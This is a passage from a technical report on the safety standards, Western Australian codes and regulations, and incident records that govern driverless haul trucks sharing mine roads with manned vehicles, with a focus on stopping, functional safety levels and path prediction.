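Every driverless machine must be able to stop itself, and people must be able to stop it from a safe distance. If the system has a remote control room, ISO requires an all-stop function there that halts every machine under the operator's control. If the risk assessment shows a need, the system must also have a separate remote stop, such as a portable device that halts all driverless machines within a certain range. After either kind of stop, the machines stay still until an operator intervenes.

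The standard sets no maximum time for these stops. The 2017 text recommends ("should") that the supplier state the expected and longest delays before the brakes engage. It is odd that the text does not require this ("shall"), because a mine cannot work out its stopping distances without these figures.

The truck must also be able to brake under control, even in adverse conditions, but only within the operating environment that the supplier specifies. The empty truck that slid into a bank on a wet ramp in 2017 shows why this limit matters. If a flooded ramp falls outside the specification, someone at the mine has to notice the water and slow or stop the trucks.

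A driverless machine must show which mode it is in, which helps human drivers predict what it will do. ISO recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous mode and a flashing green light for manual mode. A further signal shows mechanics approaching a stopped truck that it will not move until somebody on board intervenes.

Separate chapters deal with positioning, the digital map, perception, navigation, the task planner and communication. The perception chapter is the one most relevant to manned vehicles, and ISO lists four ways in which perception can fail:

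- The system misses an object or detects it too late, as when a pickup comes out from behind a stockpile.
- It detects an object that does not exist, which dust can cause.
- It detects a real object but gets its position wrong.
- It misclassifies the object, for instance by taking a tumbleweed for a vehicle.

All four are errors about the truck's current surroundings. A truck could detect a pickup on time, locate it to the centimetre and label it correctly, and still wrongly predict whether the pickup will turn.

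ISO defines situational awareness as perceiving the elements in the environment and comprehending their meaning, and adds that it "could include a projection of the future status of perceived elements". The word "could" makes prediction optional, whereas Verster and colleagues count it as a full stage of situational awareness. The ISO definition is closer to what mines do now, since a system that stops for anything nearby does not need to predict whether a pickup is about to turn.

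### How reliable a stop has to be

A truck that detects a pickup can still hit it if the electronics that command the brakes have failed. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems responding correctly, including when components fail. IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. ISO 13849 covers the control systems of machinery, and ISO 19014 covers those of earth-moving machines, including haul trucks. ISO 17757 refers engineers to these standards for the "appropriate" performance level but does not specify one.

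A performance level is a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest). Tiusanen and colleagues explain that each grade stands for a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unavailable when needed. A broken sensor that makes the truck stop reduces production but does not count as a dangerous failure.

In ISO 13849, three choices determine the performance level required of a safety function, such as one that stops a haul truck when a manned vehicle is in its path.

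1. **Severity.** The injury is either slight or serious, and serious includes permanent injury and death. A loaded truck can crush a pickup, so the injury is serious.
2. **Exposure.** People are in danger either seldom or frequently. As a guide, more than once every 15 minutes is frequent. On a haul road that trucks share with hundreds of manned vehicles, exposure is frequent. In an area where one escorted pickup enters per shift, it is probably seldom.
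3. **Avoidance.** The person in danger either has a realistic chance of avoiding the harm or has almost none. A driver who sees the truck from far away and has room to pull over has a chance. A driver who meets it at a blind junction does not.

The table gives the result for each combination, with the severity always serious. The last column is an example for a fleet of 50 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year and only just meet the grade.

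| Exposure | Can the driver avoid the truck? | Required level | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom | Yes | c | 3 in a million | 0.9 |
| Seldom | Hardly | d | 1 in a million | 0.3 |
| Frequent | Yes | d | 1 in a million | 0.3 |
| Frequent | Hardly | e | 1 in 10 million | 0.03 |

For mixed traffic, the answer is therefore d or e. A dangerous failure leads to a collision only if a vehicle gets in the way before anyone notices the fault, so collisions from this cause would be rarer than the last column suggests.

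Levels d and e differ only in the third choice. If engineers assume that pickup drivers can get out of the way, they can build a stopping function that fails ten times as often. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's case of a driver who seemed to trust the truck to stop casts doubt on this assumption, because a level d assessment would have relied partly on that driver to get out of the way. Engineers should claim level d only with some evidence that drivers at that mine do give way.

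ISO 19014-1, *Earth-moving machinery* (2018), adapts the method to machines such as haul trucks. It also starts from the severity of the injury, then assesses exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm, which it calls controllability. The exposure step is more detailed and depends on an application profile, which describes how the machine is actually used. An annex gives worked examples that calculate exposure from three variables. The result is the required machine performance level. Under ISO 19014-2 (2022), engineers then evaluate the level that the hardware achieves, which must be at least as high.

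A manufacturer does not have to do the first part from scratch. Another document in the series lists required performance levels for common functions and types of machine, together with the assumptions behind them, but a mine with nine manned vehicles for every driverless truck should check that the assumed exposure is similar to its own. BSI's *earth moving machinery functional safety tables of performance levels* summarises this document. ISO is revising the first part of the series, and voting on the draft closed in April 2024.

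The performance level also affects how a truck may use a forecast of another vehicle's path. If the forecast can only add stops, the requirement applies to the safety envelope and the brakes. But if it can cancel a stop, the forecasting software becomes part of the stopping function and, in mixed traffic, would itself have to meet level d or e. This is much harder to demonstrate for software that estimates human behaviour than for a brake valve.

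The Global Mining Guidelines Group has written a guideline on applying functional safety to autonomous mining systems. According to International Mining, one of its main aims is to get the industry to agree on what to expect and require. Suppliers, consultants, mine operators, regulators and system integrators helped write or review it, and the group expects to update it as standards change. Agreement is valuable because the choices in the example are matters of judgement. A supplier who sells one system to many mines has a reason to assume few pickups and alert drivers, but a mine that buys it may have many pickups and inattentive drivers.

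The group also has guidance on introducing autonomous systems and on system safety, an approach that considers how people, machines and procedures work together. Reliability figures for single functions are insufficient. In the 2018 collision between a manually restarted truck and a passing driverless one, for example, no component failed.

### Errors without a fault

A wrong forecast is also an error that can happen when no part is broken. For example, the sensors and the computer may work perfectly, but the software expects a pickup to carry straight on and the pickup turns. The calculation of dangerous failures per hour does not include this error, so a truck with a level e stopping function could still make it often.

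Car engineers call this problem the safety of the intended functionality. Tiusanen and colleagues describe an early road-vehicle specification for it, ISO/PAS 21448, which aims to reduce the number of unsafe situations, including those nobody has thought of yet. Engineers look for events that trigger a wrong response, analyse the scenarios and often add a period of real-life testing. Tiusanen and colleagues warn that the specification is not easy to apply and requires a lot of analysis and testing.

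ISO is drafting a counterpart for earth-moving machinery, ISO 6135. It will cover design, verification, validation and use, including misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A pickup driver who cuts in front of a truck because it always brakes seems to fall near that boundary. The draft excludes machines that continue to learn after development, so it would not cover a predictor that retrained itself every night on the mine's traffic, but it could cover one with fixed software.

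This draft had reached committee consultation. A companion, ISO 25366, *Earth-moving machinery*, was at an even earlier stage in June 2026, as a working draft. It would use methods from human-factors research to assess automated systems that replace or support an operator. It concerns control systems whose output is uncertain, as is the case for most trajectory prediction.

Both drafts use the levels of automation in ISO 7334, *Earth-moving machinery* (2025). ISO 7334 contains definitions and no safety requirements, but two of its ideas are useful for haul roads.

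The first distinguishes between the conditions the manufacturer designed the machine for, those the mine expects it to meet, and those around it at a given moment. A manufacturer may design a truck to handle dry T-junctions, and the mine may expect it to meet only these. If a grader then opens a second track beside the road and it rains, the truck is driving in conditions that neither the manufacturer nor the mine considered.

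The second is the minimum risk condition, an operating state in which the risk is acceptable. ISO's example is a machine on a haul road that has a system failure and leaves the active road before it stops. Many current systems stop the truck where it is, which can endanger a water cart following behind if the truck stops in the lane just over a crest. But leaving the road requires working steering, a reliable position and a place to pull off, and a truck with a serious fault may lack any of these.

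### Detection and braking on manned machines

ISO 17757 deals with driverless machines. Other standards cover collision-avoidance equipment for human operators, including drivers of haul trucks, graders and dozers in the same mine.

The older one, ISO 16001, covers visibility aids such as cameras and mirrors, and object detection systems. The newer series starts with ISO 21815-1, *Earth-moving machinery* (2022), and covers systems that warn the operator or intervene. ISO draws the line between the two standards by what the equipment can work out:

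| Equipment | Standard | What it does | Who judges the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility aid | ISO 16001 | Shows the surroundings | Operator |
| Object detection system | ISO 16001 | Warns of an object in the detection zone | Operator |
| Collision warning system | ISO 21815 | Warns according to the level of risk | Operator and system |
| Collision avoidance system | ISO 21815 | Slows, stops or holds the machine | Operator and system |

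An object detection system on a grader would sound an alarm for every pickup parked beside the road. A collision warning system also measures the grader's own speed and gives each object a collision risk level, which determines whether a collision is foreseeable. This depends on the system's assumptions about how the machines will move, which ISO 21815-1 does not prescribe.

ISO 21815-3 (2023) comes closer to addressing path prediction than the previous part of the series. It covers forward and reverse motion and sets requirements for calculating distances and determining risk levels. Its annex on "Estimating the path", about four pages long, is informative, not mandatory, so a supplier can comply while estimating paths differently, including as a straight line.

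ISO 21815 covers only slowing, stopping and preventing motion, not steering around an obstacle. It also allows a system to cover only some speeds or directions of travel. One type works at manoeuvring speeds, for example below 10 km/h, and must cover every direction of travel. Another works at higher speeds and may cover only the forward direction. The second type does not help human-driven haul trucks when they reverse at the dump.

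An installed system does not always intervene. The operator may be able to override it temporarily, after which it returns to normal by itself, and an authorised person may be able to put it on stand-by with a password or key. A driverless truck's safety calculation should therefore not assume that an approaching grader fitted with such a system will brake automatically.

The coverage of pickups is a bigger gap. The series applies to earth-moving, underground mining and road construction machinery, not pickups, so the standard includes a pickup as something to detect but not as a machine that should brake. Yet pickups are among the vehicles that have crossed in front of driverless trucks in Western Australia.

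The tests in ISO 21815-1 are also undemanding. They take place on a hard, dry surface, without rain or snow that affects the result, and normally on a slope of no more than 1% in the direction of travel, although a haul ramp can be ten times as steep. The integrator runs each test three times, so a system that fails half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. A pass therefore shows that the equipment can work but gives little information about how often it will. ISO describes the procedures as minimum requirements and leaves more detailed ones to other parts of the series.

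The integrator can also set the pass criteria, using information from the manufacturers. The standard requires the system to minimise both unnecessary and missed interventions. Reducing one tends to increase the other, but the standard gives no permitted rate for either.

ISO 21815 leaves responsibility for safe operation with the operator, because current technology cannot warn of or prevent every collision. This makes sense for a grader with a driver in the cab, but OpenAutonomy suggests using ISO 21815 equipment as an independent braking layer on driverless trucks, which have no driver to step in if the equipment misses a hazard. Part 2 specifies an on-board communication interface for connecting the equipment, but ISO says it does not intend the series to require plug-and-play compatibility. The device maker, the truck maker and the integrator still have to agree on the details, and the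 integrator has to assess the risk of the combined system.

### Linking haulage and fleet systems

ISO 23725 covers the connection between an autonomous haulage system and a fleet management system, which handles dispatch. With a common interface, a mine could buy the two systems from different suppliers. Genorma lists the standard as published.

Information sent over this link could make some forecasts unnecessary. When the dispatch software assigns a human-driven haul truck to a dump, the driverless trucks could in principle get its destination from the software instead of inferring it from the truck's movements. The driver might still take a wrong turn, and pickups usually have no assignment. Genorma also lists a proposal for a standard on how remotely operated, autonomous and manned mining equipment work together. Such a standard could help with pickups, but the proposal is only at the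 first stage of ISO's process.

### Why the standards set few numerical limits

A standard for driverless machines can set firm numerical limits, as ISO 3691-4 does for driverless industrial trucks such as automated forklifts. Tiusanen and colleagues report that in a restricted zone such a truck may travel at no more than 0.3 m/s if it cannot detect people ahead, and no more than 1.2 m/s if it can. The system that detects a person and stops the truck must reach performance level d.

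These limits work because warehouses are alike, with flat, dry floors. At 1.2 m/s, a truck that brakes at 1.5 m/s² stops in half a metre. But the haul truck in the earlier braking example needs nearly five times as much distance to stop on a 10% descent as on a 10% climb. A single detection distance for all mines would be too short on some roads and cause needless stops on others, which is a good reason to leave distances to each site's risk assessment.

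ISO gives another reason in the introduction to ISO 21815-1. Collision-avoidance algorithms "are not yet mature and well understood", and the committee wanted to encourage innovation without favouring any technology. In 2020, Tiusanen and colleagues also saw a gap between what the standards required and what available technology could do. A strict limit on missed detections might have left mines with no compliant system to buy.

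These reasons apply less to test methods. A committee could specify a dust cloud, a pickup and a set of approach angles without setting a minimum detection distance for every truck. Suppliers would publish their results, and each mine would judge whether they were adequate for its own ramps. Without such a test, two suppliers can both report that their trucks detect vehicles in dust but mean quite different things.

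A mine can still set its own measurable requirement. For the 10% descent in the braking example, with a two-second delay, the risk assessment could require trucks travelling at 40 km/h to detect a stationary pickup 140 metres away, by day, at night and in ordinary dust, or to drive more slowly if they cannot.

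## Codes and laws of mining regulators

Governments decide whether anyone outside the mine must check a driverless fleet before it operates among pickups. Western Australia expects the mine to show that its whole operation will be safe, and gives the regulator time to object. South Africa prescribes automatic braking. The European Union puts most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. None of the three explicitly requires a truck to predict where a human driver will go.

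### Western Australia's 2015 code

In 2015, Western Australia released the world's first code of practice for autonomous mining, according to Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining*. The state's mines minister, Bill Marmion, argued that a state at the forefront of the technology should also lead in using it safely. A working group of officials, mine operators and equipment makers produced the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The group held a joint workshop with the ISO committee drafting ISO 17757, which helped keep the two documents consistent.

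The code covers driverless trucks, loaders, drills and dozers in every kind of mine except underground coal mines. It excludes remote operations centres, which leaves a gap for mines such as Roy Hill, whose control room is in Perth.

A mine may depart from the code if its own method is at least as safe. But a court can use the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and rely on it to decide which precautions were reasonably practicable. An inspector can also refer to it when ordering a mine to improve something or stop work.

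The code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most of what it contains about driverless trucks is a "should".

### Duties of builders and operators

The code divides the work between system builders, who design, supply or install the system, and system operators, who use it. They can agree to split the tasks differently.

Builders take part in the first risk assessment of the site, establish which standards the system will meet, and tell the mine which risks remain after all the safeguards. They also supply performance figures for the mine's safety plans, such as the system's response time. Supplying the response time is only a recommendation, as it is in the 2017 edition of ISO 17757.

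Mine operators decide whether automation suits the site. They keep the system within the builder's specifications, consult workers, and train everyone on site about the hazards, including people who don't work directly with the driverless trucks. They also audit the parts the mine supplies, such as the radio network and the positioning system. This duty matters because an order to stop for a pickup truck may travel over a network that the haul truck's builder neither installed nor maintains.

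### At least as safe as a mine with drivers

The code's central test is that the controls should give "equivalent or better safety performance" compared with what could reasonably be expected of a non-autonomous operation. The controls should meet this test even if the system loses communications.

The second part is hard to meet because a driverless truck that loses its link has to rely on its own sensors or stop at once, whereas a human driver whose radio fails can still see a pickup and brake for it. Jimblebar's trucks often slid out of their lanes when they stopped at once, so stopping does not automatically pass the test. The code's definition of a safe state reflects this, since it allows the equipment to be running or shut down as long as a hazardous event is unlikely if autonomous activity continues. Elsewhere, though, the code describes failing safe simply as shutting down.

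The first part of the test is hard to prove by counting collisions. Suppose a mine with human drivers has one serious collision every two years on average. If the driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous, it has a 61% chance of having no serious collisions in its first year. The mine would need about six years without a serious collision to be 95% confident that the new fleet is safer. Before the trucks start, the mine has to rely on engineering analysis, tests and experience from other sites.

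The test also applies to the operation as a whole. Taking drivers out of haul trucks removes them from danger, so the total risk can fall even if the risk to each remaining pickup driver rises. A mine could therefore pass the test while making the job more dangerous for its surveyors and mechanics. A separate comparison for people in manned vehicles would show this, but the code does not call for one.

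### Separation where possible

The code recommends separating the driverless fleet from manned operations "where possible" and considering separate roads for light vehicles. It advises mines to start small and simple and build up gradually. Where driverless and manned vehicles have to meet, the mine should control access, set rules for their interactions, and have procedures for switching machines and areas between autonomous and manual operation.

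One hazard it lists is an intersection that exists on the digital map but has not been built on the ground. A driverless truck would then follow the mapped layout while a pickup driver followed the actual one. Even a good method of predicting the pickup's path would be unreliable if the software used the wrong junction layout.

The code includes perception and collision avoidance only as examples of layers of protection and sets no minimum detection range. However, it lists how people respond to warnings and whether they respect exclusion zones among the matters a mine should address.

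### Commissioning and later changes

Before handover, the builder and operator should test the safety systems, the trucks' performance and how the parts work together. The code recommends a suitable test area, for example one segregated from the rest of the mine, and written procedures carried out by competent people. Each result should be traceable to the system version that produced it, and unresolved defects should go through a formal process. The code sets no number of test runs and no pass rate, so a mine could follow it and still test the approach of a pickup in dust only a few times.

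The code is stricter about later changes. Someone with the right authority should approve a change to the design or settings before it is made, and the mine should review and test the system afterwards. The mine should also keep a log of changes and retrain people whose work they affect. These provisions would apply to a forecasting model that supports braking whenever the supplier updated it, even if the truck looked the same.

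### Which incidents mines report

An appendix to the code sorts incidents specific to driverless machines by whether the mine has to report them.

| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| A malfunction takes the truck out of its designated area | Yes |
| The truck starts without the all-clear | Yes |
| The truck fails to stop, turn or change speed on command | Yes |
| The truck hits a person, vehicle or property | Yes |
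| Near miss with an oncoming vehicle | Potentially |
| The truck fails to start | No |

The list does not include stops that work as intended. If a pickup cuts across a junction and the truck brakes with 30 metres to spare, the mine may have nothing to report, although such events would show how often drivers fail to give way. The reports will therefore tend to capture failures of the system better than successful avoidance. The appendix also refers to sections of the 1994 mining safety act, but mines now report under newer rules.

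### How the code stands today

Western Australia's work health and safety laws replaced the safety parts of the 1994 act on 31 March 2022, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Minerals safety*. The code still refers to the old act and to a project management plan that mines submitted under it.

Western Australia still uses the code. WorkSafe WA's page for it, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, dates from February 2025, and the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Codes of practice* describes the content of older guidance as "still valid". The state's 2026 roads code also refers readers to the autonomous mining code for details.

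None of these statements is a formal approval under section 274 of the Work Health and Safety Act 2020, the kind of approval that gives the 2026 code its legal status. The 2015 code is therefore best read as current official advice with a less certain legal status. The legally binding duties are in the regulations.

### Forty-five days' notice

The Government of Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* (2022) use the term "externally-controlled plant" for machines, including autonomous ones, that have no operator on board or touching them. When a mine plans how to manage its roads, it must consider how these machines interact with other machines and pedestrians, as well as intersections, blind spots, dust, drivers' lines of sight and anti-collision devices. The regulations do not prescribe what the mine should conclude.

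Introducing driverless mobile machines, or making a "substantial change" to them, counts as a high-risk mining activity, so the mine must notify the regulator and normally wait 45 days before going ahead. This is the main official check before driverless trucks run among manned vehicles. The notice includes the design and safety features, the operating environment and its limits, the risk assessment with its controls, and the planned operations.

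The regulator reviews the notice and can extend, shorten or waive the waiting period. According to WorkSafe WA, a notice counts as acknowledged after 45 days unless the regulator has told the mine in writing that the notice is incomplete or that the wait will be longer. A mine can therefore start without the regulator having decided that its trucks are safe. Under the Government of Western Australia's general rules for high-risk activities, the mine may run the trucks only in the way the notice specifies. It must also give a copy of the notice to the workers' health and safety representatives, who may well know things about a junction that the risk assessment missed.

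Letting a learned forecast cancel stops that the old system would have made would probably count as a substantial change, because it changes a safety function. Correcting a label on a display probably would not. A predictor that retrained itself every night could not operate under this scheme if each new version needed its own 45-day notice, but a supplier could avoid the problem by releasing a fixed version a few times a year.

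The argument for this kind of regulation is that mines differ too much for one rule and that each operator knows its own mine's traffic best. A similar argument supports leaving numerical limits out of ISO 17757. This flexibility is also the main weakness, because the operator chooses the assumptions in its risk assessment, and an inspector needs a lot of expertise to find an optimistic one within 45 days.

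### The 2026 roads code

In August 2026 the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety published a code on mine traffic, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026). Its short section on autonomous machines largely adapts the advice from 2015, replacing the old project management plan with the high-risk notice. It adds a more specific list of risks, including overwatered roads. A truck can lose traction and slide on these when it brakes in an emergency, as the empty truck did on the wet ramp in 2017. Water-cart operators should spray in patches, particularly on slopes, at junctions and wherever vehicles brake.

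The rest of the code matters more for mixed traffic because it requires mines to consider collision-avoidance technology as a safeguard against vehicle accidents or give reasons for leaving it out. This encourages mines to adopt the technology without forcing them to install a system that works badly on their roads, but its effect depends on whether inspectors accept weak reasons. The code describes equipment that calculates vehicles' positions and paths, exchanges them by radio and warns drivers who may collide, but it doesn't specify how to calculate the paths.

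#### Separate roads and working areas

Light vehicles should have their own roads where practicable, but the code warns that these roads should not create new crossings that increase the overall risk. A pickup road that runs beside a haul road for two kilometres but crosses it three times may be more dangerous than a shared road with one well-designed junction.

If a mine cannot keep vehicles of different sizes apart, it should set up restricted working areas. All machines there must stop before a service vehicle or pedestrian enters. At a dump, for example, the trucks would wait while a mechanic drove in. This removes the need to predict the mechanic's path, but the mine loses production every time.

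The code also recommends an earth bank between opposing lanes in places such as foggy stretches and left-hand bends on descents (traffic in Western Australia keeps left). The bank reduces the need for software to estimate whether an oncoming truck is about to leave its side of the road.

#### Junctions that make drivers easier to predict

On an open, unmarked junction, a pickup could take almost any path. The code's junction design removes many of them:

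- Roads should meet at 90 degrees, give or take five, and preferably in a T. Mines should avoid Y-shaped junctions, such as the one in the near miss described earlier.
- An island of earth one metre high and at least 20 metres long should divide the approach, so drivers cannot cut the corner.
- Banks beside the road should drop to one metre for at least the last 50 metres. A pickup driver, whose eyes are about 1.5 metres above the ground, can then see over them.
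- Two staggered T-junctions can replace a crossroads. They should be 50 metres apart at speeds up to 40 km/h and 75 metres apart at 60 km/h.

If the main flow of traffic changes direction, the mine should rebuild the junction to match rather than just move the signs, presumably because drivers will keep going by the shape of the road. Matching the layout to the traffic helps both human drivers and forecasting software, even in vehicles that have no transmitter. But rebuilding junctions that last only a month is expensive, and the code allows lower standards on temporary roads.

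Drivers tend to ignore a speed limit that seems too low for the road, and may then take other limits less seriously. The code therefore advises mines to fix an isolated defect in the road instead of lowering the limit there. A mine can slow its driverless trucks through software, but pickup drivers may not slow down too.

#### How far a driver needs to see

The code calculates the stopping sight distance in metres as

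(reaction time + brake delay) × V / 3.6 + V² / (254 × (d + 0.01g)),

where the times are in seconds, V is the speed in km/h, d is the friction factor and g is the gradient in percent, negative downhill. The first term is the distance the truck covers before the brakes take hold, and the second is the braking distance.

Drivers on the main road at a junction need to see further, so the code adds the distance they travel in three seconds. This gives them time to see a vehicle approaching on the side road and still stop if it stalls across their lane. The table gives the results of both calculations for a truck travelling at 40 km/h with a total delay of two seconds. The first two rows use the code's default friction factor of 0.47, and the others use the braking rate of 1.5 m/s² from the earlier example.

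| Condition | To stop | At a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Default, level road | 36 m | 69 m |
| Default, down a 10% slope | 39 m | 73 m |
| Weaker braking, level road | 63 m | 97 m |
| Weaker braking, down a 10% slope | 141 m | 174 m |

The default corresponds to braking at about 4.6 m/s² on a good, dry road. The code recommends friction tests at the site over the default. A mine that used the default for a truck with weaker braking could build junctions with less than half the visibility they need.

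A stricter provision elsewhere in the code guards against this by requiring a mine's separation and stopping distances to exceed the measured stopping distance of its slowest-stopping vehicle in the worst conditions. These include a wet descent, top speed, a full load, bald tyres and a tired driver. If no distance is long enough, as on the very slippery descent in the earlier example, the mine would have to keep trucks off the ramp until it dried.

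These formulas assume a human driver. For a driverless truck, engineers would have to replace the reaction time with the delays in detection, computing and radio, and measure visibility from the sensors instead of the driver's eyes. The code gives no values for this. A human driver can use the extra three seconds to judge whether the other vehicle will give way. A truck that doesn't make this judgement could use the time to start braking, but it would also brake for many pickups that were about to stop anyway.

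### Rules elsewhere

New South Wales has a notification scheme similar to Western Australia's. According to NSW Resources' *High risk activities notification*, the regulator can review a mine's planning and controls before certain high-risk activities begin, and notice periods vary by activity. The NSW Government's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Regulation 2022* includes a section on the movement of mobile machines among its controls for all mines.

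The United States relies more on the mine's own programme. In December 2023, the Mine Safety and Health Administration issued a rule that requires mines to have a written safety programme for mobile equipment on the surface, in which they identify hazards, plan maintenance and training, and evaluate whether to adopt feasible new safety technology. They must consult miners and review the programme at least once a year. Inspectors can examine it, but the rule does not require the agency's approval before driverless trucks start. This puts little burden on small quarries, but an inspector may not see a weak plan until the trucks are running.

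South Africa's rules are much more prescriptive. Where diesel machines in an open pit pose a significant risk of colliding, they must detect each other and warn both operators. Since December 2022, they must also slow down and brake automatically if neither operator acts. Automatic braking has the great advantage of not depending on a driver's response to a warning, and an inspector can check whether the equipment is there. The disadvantage is that the same requirement covers easy and difficult sites, including wet ramps where needless braking is dangerous. The rule also does not specify how the equipment should determine that a collision is likely, which requires at least a simple forecast of the vehicles' paths.

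The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers products and, as corrected that year, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets the safety requirements before they sell it. The regulation has specific provisions for mobile machines that drive themselves, including human supervision and protection of people nearby. It also requires an independent body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A path predictor that kept learning and could cancel a stop would probably belong in this category, but it is less clear whether one with fixed software would.

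An independent assessor would find some errors that a mine lacks the staff and access to find. But the assessor would examine the product before it reached a particular pit, and software that predicted vehicles' paths well at tidy T-junctions might do badly where two worn tracks merge.

| Jurisdiction | What someone has to show | Who checks | What the rule prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | The mine has assessed and controlled the risks of its planned operation | Regulator, during a 45-day wait | Mostly an outcome |
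| United States | The mine has a written safety programme | The mine, then inspectors | A process |
| South Africa | Machines detect, warn and brake where the collision risk is significant | The mine, then inspectors | A technical function |
| European Union | The product meets safety requirements | Manufacturer, and an independent body for some components | Mostly outcomes, with some required functions |

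The approaches can be combined, since a product assessment covers the software and a site notice covers the roads and traffic. For example, a mine in Western Australia could ask its supplier for an independent assessment of a path predictor and attach this to its 45-day notice. The regulator would then mainly need to check whether the test conditions resembled the mine's junctions, dust and drivers.

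## What incident reports show

Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for detailed public reports of incidents with driverless mining machines and found them only in Australia. Their main source is Western Australia's database of short summaries, which describes 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle entered a truck's assigned path. In ten, a truck lost traction on a wet road, and in another ten a mechanical or electrical part failed. The rest vary and include a lightning strike that made an unoccupied truck's tyre explode.

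These counts are not enough to determine whether predicting the other vehicle's path would have prevented any of the incidents, because that depends on the details of each one. The 2014 collision with the water cart is among the best documented.

### The water cart and the unmarked junction

The collision happened on a night shift at Jimblebar on 16 August 2014. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop to bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked the intersection on the ground.

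A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn and, on realising this, tried to get out of the way. The vehicles collided, significantly damaging the truck and leaving the driver with minor injuries.

WorkSafe Western Australia lists three direct causes:

- The paths of the truck and the water cart crossed.
- The mine had released the loop for use without marking the intersection or telling people what it was for.
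- The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart in its path, and could not respond in time.

It adds two contributory causes. The mine had inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system, and the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going, although a display in the cart showed the truck's path.

The driver's failure to foresee the turn and the truck's late response need separate remedies. Where traffic keeps left, a right turn crosses the oncoming lane, and a driver who sees no junction has no reason to expect a turn. The only sign of it was on the screen. Haight and Burgess-Limerick treat the case mainly as a loss of situational awareness by the driver, which is accurate but puts too little emphasis on the mine's failure to mark the junction. A few marker posts, a radio call or a rule against releasing unmarked junctions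 could have prevented the collision without any forecasting.

The regulator's account suggests that the truck responded late because it reacted only once the cart was in its path, not when the cart was heading there. In the earlier braking example, a truck at 40 km/h needs 41 metres to stop even if it brakes without delay. The cart was driving along the road towards the turn, so a simple prediction that extended its path in a straight line would probably have given an earlier warning.

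*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports that driverless trucks in Western Australian mines gained a "predicted travel capability" only after the water-cart collision. This capability detects vehicles heading for a truck's route much earlier than before, so that the truck can slow down before they meet. Mines have therefore used some path prediction for years, and the collision is a good argument for it.

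The Jimblebar incident is a weaker argument for software that learns from recorded driving. When the mine's trucks had drivers, water carts had to give way to them. A model trained on drivers who followed this rule might have predicted that the cart would slow down, but the cart's driver did not know there was a junction ahead. The driver's attempt to get clear would also have been hard for any software to predict.

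Western Australia released its code for autonomous mining the next year. Canadian Mining Journal's *Western Australia launches code for autonomous mining systems* reports that the code took 18 months to develop, so the work had begun before the collision.

A smaller incident in May 2018 also came from an error in the digital map. Someone entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill rig, which then drove past a line of cones into an area where people were working. The rig stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill after workers called the control room. The manned drill was where it belonged, so a forecast of its movements would not have helped.

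### Restarting after a stop

A truck normally stops when it loses its radio link, and a sudden stop can make it slide, as earlier sections described. In three other incidents, the trucks became dangerous when they started moving again.

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron-ore mine lost its Wi-Fi connection while reversing and stopped. According to a press account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it, and the truck stayed where it was but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that there was clearly some kind of error involving communication between the truck and the control room. The denial is hard to accept in any ordinary sense of "failed", because the truck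 hit an obstacle that its system had detected.

*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes a similar case at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. During a communications outage, the operator of a manned excavator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back. A driverless truck that had been waiting to reverse towards the excavator then backed into it before the operator could move the boom away. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder, but nobody was hurt. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, and the inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after an outage.

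People were in more danger in Western Australia on 29 December 2019. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator at the time, gives this sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several manned vehicles lost contact with the control system.
2. The system placed a safety bubble around each of these vehicles, which stopped two driverless trucks nearby.
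3. Staff thought that the trucks themselves had lost contact and could not move. They sent two operators to drive them away manually and began deactivating the other vehicles in the area.
4. Deactivating the last vehicle removed the last bubble. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off as the operators were about to board.

One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped aside as the second truck drove past. The trucks had not detected either person, and the operators had not checked the lights that show a truck's mode. DMIRS told mines to review their boarding procedures so that they clearly define when a truck is safe to approach and workers can recognise this in the field. It also told mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control.

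Predicting paths would have helped little in any of these cases. The parked truck and the excavator were stationary, so even a perfect forecast would only have shown them staying where they were. In the third case, the trucks had not detected the people, so they could not have predicted where those people would go.

The weakness in all three events was that a truck could start moving again after a stop without anyone checking the area around it. ISO 17757 requires machines to stay still after an all-stop until an operator intervenes, but the two trucks in 2019 made a different kind of stop, which ended automatically. Requiring a person to approve every restart would have made all three events less likely, though it would reduce production after each network failure.

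People can also wrongly approve a restart. At Jimblebar, a truck detected a windrow (a long bank of piled rock) that nobody had entered in the digital map. A worker saw nothing that seemed to be in the way and cleared the obstacle in the software, and the truck reversed over the bank.

### Wet roads

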